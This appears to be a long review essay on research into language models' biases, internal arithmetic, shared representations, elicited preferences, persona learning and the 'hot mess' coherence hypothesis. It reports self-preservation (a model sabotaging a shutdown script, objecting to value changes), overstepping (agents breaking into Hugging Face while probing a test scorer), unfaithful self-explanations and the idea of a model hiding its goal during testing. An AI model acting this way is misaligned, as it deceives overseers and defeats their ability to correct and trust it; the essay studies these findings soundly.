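Warnings about bias also work differently in language models than in people. Intelligent people tend to avoid biases better when they know what to guard against. *CogBias* (2026) reports that when three models were given instructions meant to reduce bias, their accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on judgements affected by framing but fell by 21 points on judgements prone to hyperbolic discounting, which is giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The paper suggests that the instructions may have interfered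 with rules of thumb that were working.

Even anchoring may not have a human cause. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models* (2025) found anchoring in simulated price negotiations and attributed such biases to the human writing that models learn from. That's plausible, but a model trained to predict text could acquire anchoring even if no human writer had ever shown it, because a number that has just appeared in a text is often a good clue to the next one.

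### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Looking inside a model should settle some of these questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, including those it uses to add two numbers.

A child learns to add 36 and 59 by starting with the units. Six and nine make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude instead used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

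The two paths together determine the sum without the model having to carry a digit, though neither is enough alone. If one path gives an estimate between 88 and 97 and the other gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning gives the steps it really took or makes up a plausible argument. When they asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. This is probably because Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. Its explanation made its reasoning seem much more human than it was.

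The method somewhat resembles human arithmetic. People often check a sum by estimating it and looking at the last digit, and Zhang and colleagues cite strong evidence that humans have separate systems for exact and approximate quantity. Psychologists have also known for decades that people give confident but wrong explanations of their own thinking, so a model's false account of how it did a sum is weak evidence that it thinks very differently from people.

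Other findings from the same research look more familiar. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short summary of the research, says that Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry and uses some of the same concepts whichever language it is working in. It also says that the methods capture only part of what happens inside a model. The addition example is about mental arithmetic, and a model that writes out its working can carry the 1 on the page as people do.

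### Whether larger models represent the world alike

The evidence so far is mixed on whether models become more like people as they become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

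A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. Researchers can't compare the lists from two networks directly, since the twelfth number in one has no connection with the twelfth in the other. But they can ask whether the same things end up close together. Take 1,000 photographs with captions, give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both. If *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours for item *i*, the score over *n* items is

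$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

When *k* is 10, a score of 0.3 means the models share three neighbours out of ten on average. By chance they would share about one in a hundred.

Huh and colleagues found that larger vision and language models had more similar representations. They suggest that a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, and that training favours the simple ones, an idea close to Minsky's sparseness principle. But the best match between a language model and a vision model scored only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

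*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that a common way of measuring similarity between models can make larger models appear to converge when they are no more alike. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each offer 100 pairs, and two with 40 offer 1,600. The best of 1,600 scores tends to be higher than the best of 100 by chance alone.

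Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the items so that photographs no longer match their captions, measuring the agreement that remains, and counting only the agreement above that level. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the growing similarity in how the models arranged items overall then largely disappeared. The models still increasingly agreed on which items were closest to each other, but they didn't agree on how far apart those items were.

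In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the correction itself can make overall similarity disappear when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. They conclude that convergence on a common overall layout is still an open question. Agreement about neighbours has held up so far.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement between models may come from accidental correlations, and asks for tests of how models use their representations. In one such test, model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network still works, the two networks' representations were interchangeable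 in practice, which a similarity score alone cannot show.

### Better vision, but less like a primate's

Machines could be becoming more like each other without becoming more like us. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the same ideal representation, the Platonic hypothesis would predict that larger models match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones.

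For several years vision networks seemed to support this. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) found that the best networks came close to matching the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a part of the brain that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers also found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted how IT neurons respond to a picture.

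*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that the relation then reversed. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they became steadily worse at predicting the responses of IT neurons and increasingly relied on different visual features from the ones IT uses. This could happen because a network that only has to name the object in a photograph can score well on pictures of boats by recognising the water, and nothing in its training discourages that.

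The same paper describes a remedy called harmonisation, which also trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that matter to people. Harmonised networks could be accurate and still predict the activity of IT neurons well, so high accuracy doesn't require a network to process images in an unfamiliar way.

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported a broader version in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a model to predict which of three pictures people would call the odd one out, used it to label many pictures, and trained other vision networks on those labels. The networks' judgments then matched people's more closely, and the networks performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

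In both cases, developers had to add the likeness to humans deliberately. This is a real problem for the view that machines will see as we do simply because they see well. However, scoring well on ImageNet is a narrow ability, and a network that has to act in the world might need features closer to ours.

### Discovering the world or copying people

If language models do come to represent things much as we do, it might be because both they and we have found the real structure of the world, or because they have learned our way of describing it. Comparisons between vision and language models can't separate these explanations, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and so decided what was worth looking at and mentioning.

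The most direct test would be to train a network on data that people did not select, such as video from cameras that nobody aims or a robot's own movements, and compare it with a language model. If the two still represented the same things as similar, the agreement would have to come mainly from the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves toward such a test by extending the hypothesis to world models, which are programs that learn to predict what will happen after an action.

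Researchers could also test cases where the world and the human record disagree. They could simulate a simple world with its own physics, write millions of descriptions of it that all contain the same false belief, and train models of different sizes on them. If larger models represented the physics correctly despite the descriptions, they would be doing more than imitating. If they instead reproduced the false belief more faithfully than smaller models did, they would be better at copying.

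When language models make the same mistakes as people, they may not have learned them from human writing. Starlings also show something like the human framing effect, so a bias found in both people and machines could come from a problem that both face. Testing this would require looking for the bias in a machine that learned nothing from people. AlphaZero is the closest available example because it learned chess by playing against itself, although the game itself is a human invention.

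## What language models prefer and pursue

AlphaZero's designers set its goal by deciding how to score a game. The developers of a language model have less control. They can describe the character they hope for and reward answers that fit it, but what the model ends up wanting, if it wants anything, depends on how training turns out. Researchers have to find out afterwards, most simply by having the model choose between options.

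### A kayak or less poverty

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible events. Some were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, and others were about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference tends to give the same letter in either order.

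They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. The method allows for some variation from one answer to the next, so each outcome has an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. The chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* depends on how large the gap between their averages is compared with their combined variation:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}, \qquad \text{chance of picking } x = \Phi(z)$$

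Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above the mean. If the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.5 and the kayak 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5, then *z* is 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

Utilities can describe a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak, its preferences form a cycle that no ranking can fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed such a cycle, compared with the quarter that would be expected if a model chose at random.

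Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of these utilities outside the forced choices. They used a model's internal activity as it read the description of an outcome to estimate how much it valued that outcome, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

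A low rate of preference cycles doesn't show that a model cares about what it chooses, since someone who always picked the alphabetically first option would have no cycles. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model sticks to one aim during a long task, which matters more for the "hot mess" hypothesis that smarter systems behave less coherently.

### Rankings nobody intended

The models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable. This does little to support the view that good reasoners discover what is right, because the models didn't develop independently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because developers train them on much of the same text. That shared text could also lead them to agree on its mistakes.

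Some of the preferences the models had learned are hard to defend. Mazeika and colleagues used comparisons between outcomes involving different numbers of people to calculate how many lives in one group a model would exchange for one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to have these preferences, and it might deny having them if asked directly.

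The order of these rankings is better supported than the ratios. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Suppose *a* is 0.5 for two groups, and their values of *b* differ by 1.15. Saving one person from the favoured group is then worth as much as saving ten from the other. If the gap in *b* were half as large, the ratio would be about three. When the curve is flat, a modest difference in utility can therefore correspond to a large difference in the number of lives.

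Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to object more to such reversals, especially when the original preference was strong. This fits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but the researchers say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. The results on power fit the thesis less well. Larger models were mostly more averse to gaining power by force, and models' moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with size.

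These preferences are ends only if they influence what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose between A and B. If they do, they are the model's "own ends", because its makers did not intend them.

### Offering models what they prefer

People usually work harder for something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

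The researchers first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. The models again ranked the outcomes consistently. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task: persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then picked the better piece without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

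Over 8,400 such pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Chance would give 50%. This might have meant only that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, or that the models were already doing their best. So Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt:

| Prompts compared | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
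| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well or no exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Simply urging the models to do better improved their work a great deal, so they were capable of better work and the judges could recognize it. The quality of a model's work differed no more between outcomes it ranked far apart than between outcomes it ranked close together. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people, the models wrote no better than in a competition with no prize.

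The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. A person who suspected that the competition was made up wouldn't try harder either. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that the models wrote worse for harmful causes, so they did not ignore the prize. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and a model might hold back because of that training whether or not it believed the money was real. A better test would offer something the experimenters could deliver, such as a choice of the next task.

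Zhou and Ackerman's results undermine the inference that a model's consistent rankings reflect desires that motivate it to work, at least for these models and prizes. The results do not cast doubt on the rankings themselves. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will scheme to get what it prefers. But a preference can do harm even if it doesn't make the model work harder. A model that advises a charity on whom to help makes the kind of choice these rankings describe, and a bias against one nationality would matter there. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, although the effects on task performance were mixed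 or absent.

### The same choice in a news article and a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings stayed the same after small changes to the question. They translated it into six other languages, reworded it, added typing errors and put it after a long stretch of unrelated programming work. The rankings hardly changed in either of the two models they tested.

Normally, though, a model faces a choice between outcomes while it is writing something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) therefore had five models choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task. They collected over 1.2 million choices. About half were between outcomes from a list of 50, similar to those in the earlier study, and the rest were between countries.

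The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across these settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of settings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Saving a life generally ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings by more than chance would explain. The changes were greatest for human lives, animals and the model's own preservation, and smallest for world events such as nuclear war.

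In a school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings. Tests that used only school essays might therefore have given an alarming picture of its preferences.

Exchange rates were less stable than the broad ranking. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any setting was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled between settings. These rates are ratios of two fitted utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues counted how many lives had equal utility, so we can't use the 2.47 figure to estimate how far GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio would move. Some of the largest shifts may also be artefacts, because a ratio can change greatly when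 its denominator is close to zero. But even the median shift is a good reason not to quote a model's exchange rate as a fixed fact.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues found a related problem when they asked six models to judge how much a customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, given a description of her tastes. If she would pay $500 for one flight and $400 for another, she should be indifferent between them when the better one costs $100 more. But the models' direct comparisons often didn't match their separate valuations. The models were guessing someone else's preferences, so the result isn't evidence of what the models themselves want. It does suggest that a model asked for values in different ways may not be using a single scale.

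Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a model's preferences change with the writing task or only its idea of what the reader expects, just as a speechwriter who works for two politicians will argue for different policies without changing her own views. The answers given with no writing task were among the most unusual of the five sets and read rather like school essays, which is a reason to doubt that they are the model's real opinions.

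Models can also endorse a principle and then choose against it. In one test from *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether they should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had them choose "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer. Small changes in the prompt often changed the choice. The test is a little unfair, since someone completing a sentence may pick the likelier word without approving of the stereotype.

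### Making the model do what it chooses

All these choices were hypothetical, because they had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this one than for creative ones like inventing metaphors, even when the answers would have been equally long. The difference was larger in more capable models.

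In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from Quora, a website where people ask strangers for advice. Wang and colleagues also let models write freely, then made up questions that this writing would answer well. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all others. Models also favored explaining concepts. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and avoided obscene questions even more strongly.

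Finally, the models chose between professional tasks and started on the one they picked. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work, and real estate came last.

The most capable models were again the most consistent, so this finding from *Utility Engineering* also holds when choices have consequences. The models agreed less about work than about questions. The typical rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for kinds of question but 0.5 to 0.6 for industries, and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. Models of similar capability tended to agree with each other.

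A preference in this study is only a disposition to choose one thing over another. Models may have preferred the leisure questions because those questions call for the kind of text a model is most likely to produce anyway. That would still be a real disposition, but it's no reason to think a model longs for leisure.

Most of these preferences resemble those of office workers, many of whom dislike drudgery and put off giving bad news, more than the alien drives some people expect trained AIs to have. The choice of tasks may explain part of the resemblance. Experiments with animals used food and so revealed little about what else the animals wanted. Similarly, these researchers offered models mostly tasks that people had thought of, so a model with a much stranger preference would have had little chance to show it.

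### A character learned from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose in their persona selection model that the assistant is a character learned from human writing, which would make the resemblance easy to explain. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to adopt particular personas, says they believe that the conversation, as well as post-training, helps determine which character appears.

This account fits the results on writing tasks well, since a school essay and a Reddit post call for different kinds of author. It can also explain preferences that nobody intended. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that if post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, the assistant inherits whatever values come with them.

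The best evidence for the account comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained models on short stories about people. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of these, the person asking for help turns rude, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. None of the characters is an AI. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on stories with polite characters gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

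Another experiment used stories about a helper who gives good advice on spreadsheets and never says she dislikes them, though her body language suggests it. After training on these stories, a second model, Kimi K2.6, became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over one that involved comforting somebody. It had apparently picked up a preference that the stories only implied.

The models copied some characters more than others. In the stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant picked up the bee habit more often than the crow habit. It also learned more readily from characters at Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious universities, although it had not been told that it had a degree.

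These experiments show that stories about human characters can give an assistant new preferences. *Story Imprinting* notes that this may be a problem for the persona selection model, because the stories weren't about AIs. If post-training has already settled which character the model plays, it isn't obvious why stories about other characters should change that character. Perhaps the model doesn't keep its characters separate, so what it learns about one helpful person affects how it plays every helpful character, including the assistant.

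*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers less direct support. Its researchers detected emotional content from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of post-trained models. The ability to represent emotions therefore seems to come from pretraining, as the persona account predicts. But recognising fear in a story is different from being afraid, so the result is evidence about where a character's motives could come from, not about whether the assistant has them.

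Zhou and Ackerman's result is hard to explain on the persona account. A conscientious human character who cared about saving lives should write a better essay if doing so would save a thousand people. The exhortations showed that the assistant was not doing its best, which counts against the explanation that it is a character who does equally good work for everyone. The persona account could still fit the result, because the assistant may treat the competition as fiction, as a sensible human character might.

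### Habits and scores

Post-training may also have given models habits by rewarding certain kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer questions on which they can be very helpful and avoid those where an answer could do harm. Developers reward both tendencies. Ratings may similarly explain why models avoid unwelcome truths, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers they like. A model trained on those ratings may learn to avoid questions that can only lead to an unpopular answer.

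Mazeika and colleagues showed that further training can easily change what a model says it prefers. They had language models play Americans with realistic backgrounds in a simulated citizens' assembly, then trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This makes it more plausible that ordinary post-training shapes preferences too, though the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of question.

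Reward doesn't obviously explain all of these preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it when they can. They also see no clear reason in the training for the models' dislike of real estate. Human text is a more likely source of the aversion to tedium, since people have long complained in writing about dull work. Models may also choose shorter lists to reduce the chance of a mistake.

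A model might also learn to pursue the score itself, which differs from having a habit that the score once rewarded. One pupil writes neatly because teachers have always praised neat work, and does so even when nobody will mark it. Another studies the marking scheme and does whatever earns marks. Their essays may be identical until the marking scheme contains a mistake, which only the second pupil will exploit. The game-playing programs that collected points by going round in circles behaved like the second pupil, although they had no awareness of being scored.

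In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked.

This fits the idea that training on scored tasks teaches a model to care about scores. But understanding a scorer helps anyone who wants to do well on a test, so it could have been an instrumental goal, and we can't tell whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake. It is also consistent with the persona account, because human writing contains many examples of people cheating in exams.

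The evidence for these accounts comes from different situations. In the persona experiments, the model was mostly talking to a user, while the agents were working on a difficult test that a program would score. A single model could behave like a helpful person in conversation and like someone taking an exam when it detects a scorer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's account is compatible with something like this.

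One could test this by training copies of one base model identically as assistants, then giving each a different amount of training on scored tasks. Each copy would then get a task in which it could either help the user or exploit a scoring error. If copies with more training on scored tasks exploited the error more often, even after the user asked them not to, that training would be displacing the assistant character. If all the copies behaved alike, the character would be more robust than the agents' interest in the scorer suggests.

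## Sixty minds ranked: whether smarter ones have more consistent aims

A language model whose aims keep changing will achieve little of what it wants. Someone who saves for a house every spring and spends the money every autumn will never own one, however well she understands mortgages. The usual fear about superintelligence is that a machine will pursue a single unintended goal consistently and with great skill, which requires coherent aims as well as intelligence.

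The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, and he considers us a hot mess of shifting goals and self-sabotage. If he is right, a superintelligence that goes wrong will probably blunder rather than relentlessly pursue the wrong goal.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tried the idea out on scientists he knew. Four people listed a total of 60 entries, with one person each covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five scientists ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed set of preferences explains the thing's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals,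 and how far it avoids undermining itself. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper he later co-wrote, the raters did not know his hypothesis, and each ranked the entries by only one of the two qualities.

Living creatures that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The same was true of organisations and machine-learning models. Raters also ranked the models well below similarly intelligent living creatures for coherence.

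Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and its results suggestive. His raters were few and had similar training, mostly in neuroscience and machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. He also suggested that we may call behaviour incoherent when we don't understand it. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look less so, because it does many more things for reasons we can't see.

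People may also mistake simple behaviour for behaviour with a consistent aim. A moth circling a lamp is easy to describe, but the circling does nothing for the moth. The people who made the lists probably thought of famous organisations. If an organisation can become famous by being either clever or single-minded, the lists will include few that are neither, and that alone could make the clever ones look less single-minded than the rest.

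The three wordings of the question also measure different things, as a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out. Anything with one simple aim scores well on the first two. The third is about parts that work against each other, as when someone repeatedly makes and breaks the same resolution. An adult with a job, three children and a half-built boat has more varied aims than a baby, who mainly wants milk and sleep, but she isn't necessarily undermining any of them.

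### What a hot mess can still achieve

Lower coherence doesn't necessarily make a mind less effective. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that the power a mind brings to its goals is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently:

$$\text{effective power} \approx \text{capability} \times \text{coherent share}$$

A mind with a capability of 100 and a coherent share of 30% has an effective power of 30, while one with a capability of 10 and a coherent share of 80% has an effective power of 8. The more capable mind's coherent share would have to fall below 8% before the other mind had more effective power. So even if the survey is right that more capable minds are less coherent, whether they have less effective power depends on how steeply coherence falls as capability rises. If capability doubles, effective power still rises unless the coherent share falls by at least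 half.

The formula assumes that the incoherent part of a mind's effort is wasted. If it worked against the goal, we would have to subtract it, and the first mind would score 30 − 70 = −40 and the second 8 − 2 = 6. We can't tell from the survey which version is closer to the truth, because one question covered both varied aims and self-undermining behaviour. In people, much of the incoherent effort seems to go into other projects, which fits multiplication better than subtraction.

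A powerful agent can also do great harm without pursuing a consistent goal. People kill vast numbers of microbes whenever they clean a sink, though few have a consistent goal concerning microbes. Raters ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws bind the whole country. A machine's incoherence is more reassuring if it would need a long, careful plan to do damage than if it already controls something important.

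### Bias and variance

The survey measured opinions. In February 2026 Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something similar in the models themselves. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They gave a model the same problem many times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

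Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose two models estimate the weight of a parcel that weighs 10 kg, and each gives its two answers equally often:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (kg) | 13 or 15 | 8 or 14 |
| Average answer | 14 | 11 |
| Bias² | 16 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 9 |
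| Error | 17 | 10 |
| Incoherence | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Model A nearly always makes the same mistake, as a machine with a wrong goal might. Model B's mistakes go in both directions, so they look more like accidents.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They did the work in the summer of 2025, so these models are now well behind the best. The tests included MMLU, a broad set of exam questions; GPQA, a set of harder science questions; SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software; and questions such as whether the model would mind being disconnected.

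Their most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers checked whether difficulty was the cause by comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts differed only slightly in accuracy, but their errors were much more incoherent.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that has little to do with the models. A short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one could plausibly end at any of them. In a detective story, the first clue may point only to the butler, but anyone who thinks about all the clues can make a case against each guest. If this is right, the finding would still help predict what failures on long tasks look like, but it would be weaker evidence that models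 lose track of their aims as they think.

Unlike letting a model run on, giving it a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because it had more chance to catch mistakes. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence more. If model B averaged nine separate estimates, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 while its bias stayed the same, and its incoherence would drop from 0.90 to 0.50. But a model can't average repeated attempts at an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

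### Whether larger models are messier

Hägele and colleagues describe the relation between incoherence and model size as inconsistent. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but slightly more incoherent on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 models incoherence did not rise with size, even on the hardest MMLU questions.

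The clearest rise came from an artificial task in which the researchers trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended closer to the target on average, and bias shrank faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

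Forum user RobertM replies in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the small networks were just bad at the task and didn't have a wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that an agent which consistently fails may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. A beginner who always hits his golf ball to the left, for example, isn't aiming for the trees. We can therefore infer little from the bias in this experiment about how often a capable machine would pursue the wrong end.

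Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory that we shouldn't expect coherence to come easily, because almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to steadily pursuing one goal. RobertM quotes Claude's reply that almost none of those ways produce grammatical English either, yet training has produced language models that write it. AI companies are now trying hard to make systems that can stick to a task for days.

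### What the number leaves out

Incoherence is a share of the error, so it doesn't depend on the error's size. Suppose a third model weighs the same parcel and answers 9.9 or 10.1 kg equally often. Its average is exactly right, so all of its tiny error is variance and its incoherence is 1, the highest possible score. A broken model that always answers 50 kg scores 0, and RobertM says a rock would too. Hägele and colleagues deliberately used a share to separate the kind of error from its frequency, and a defender of the paper replied to RobertM that nobody is trying to predict the behaviour of rocks. That reply answers the objection about rocks, but a model that is nearly always right, the kind companies hope to build, can still score as highly incoherent.

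Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that this problem is especially bad in the multiple-choice tests behind the comparisons of size. Letters have no ordinary average, so the paper used a formula based on logarithms, which treats the most common answer as the model's average answer. If *m* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and *r* the share that give the right one, the incoherence on a question comes out at roughly

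$$\frac{1-m}{1-r}$$

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

A model's overall incoherence can therefore rise just because the model improves. For example, two models might each answer ten questions ten times. The weaker model always gets five questions wrong in the same way, and gets each of the other five right eight times out of ten. It makes 60 errors, 10 of which depart from its usual answer, so its overall incoherence is 10/60, or 0.17. The stronger model always gets the first five right, and gets each of the others right nine times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer only 5 times, half as often as the weaker model, but those are its only errors, so its overall incoherence is 5/5, or 1, which is six times as high.

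Graham and colleagues then applied four simpler measures to the same data, including how often two attempts at a question give different answers. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, even on the hardest questions. This removes most of the support for the idea that larger models are less coherent. The finding about long reasoning is less affected. Models get more questions wrong when they reason for longer, so the flaw in the formula should make their errors look more coherent, but Hägele and colleagues saw the opposite.

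Varying one's behaviour can also be the best strategy. The chimpanzees did so well in the touch-screen games partly because their choices were hard to predict. A program that played such a game perfectly would vary its moves too, and a researcher who counted variation as noise could mistake its skill for confusion.

The most serious limitation is that the method needs a known right answer, such as the correct letter on an exam or a software test that the model's code should pass. If a machine had a hidden goal and behaved well during testing to gain people's trust, its only visible errors would be accidental, and it would score as a harmless hot mess. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure much about hidden or open-ended goals. They also accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, but they don't think their own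 tests contained important mistakes of that kind.

One author replied to RobertM in the comments and agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The measure is called "incoherence" in the conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. The revised summary also limits its claim about model size to errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* still says its results suggest that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, but exam questions and software repairs from 2025 are weak evidence for that.

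### Contradictions on clear questions

A model may give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, apparently to protect themselves. Most of the resistance disappeared when other researchers clarified that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. GPT-4o had seemed to value people of different nationalities differently, but when researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

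So Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into groups that no single honest speaker could hold together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the effective number of positions is

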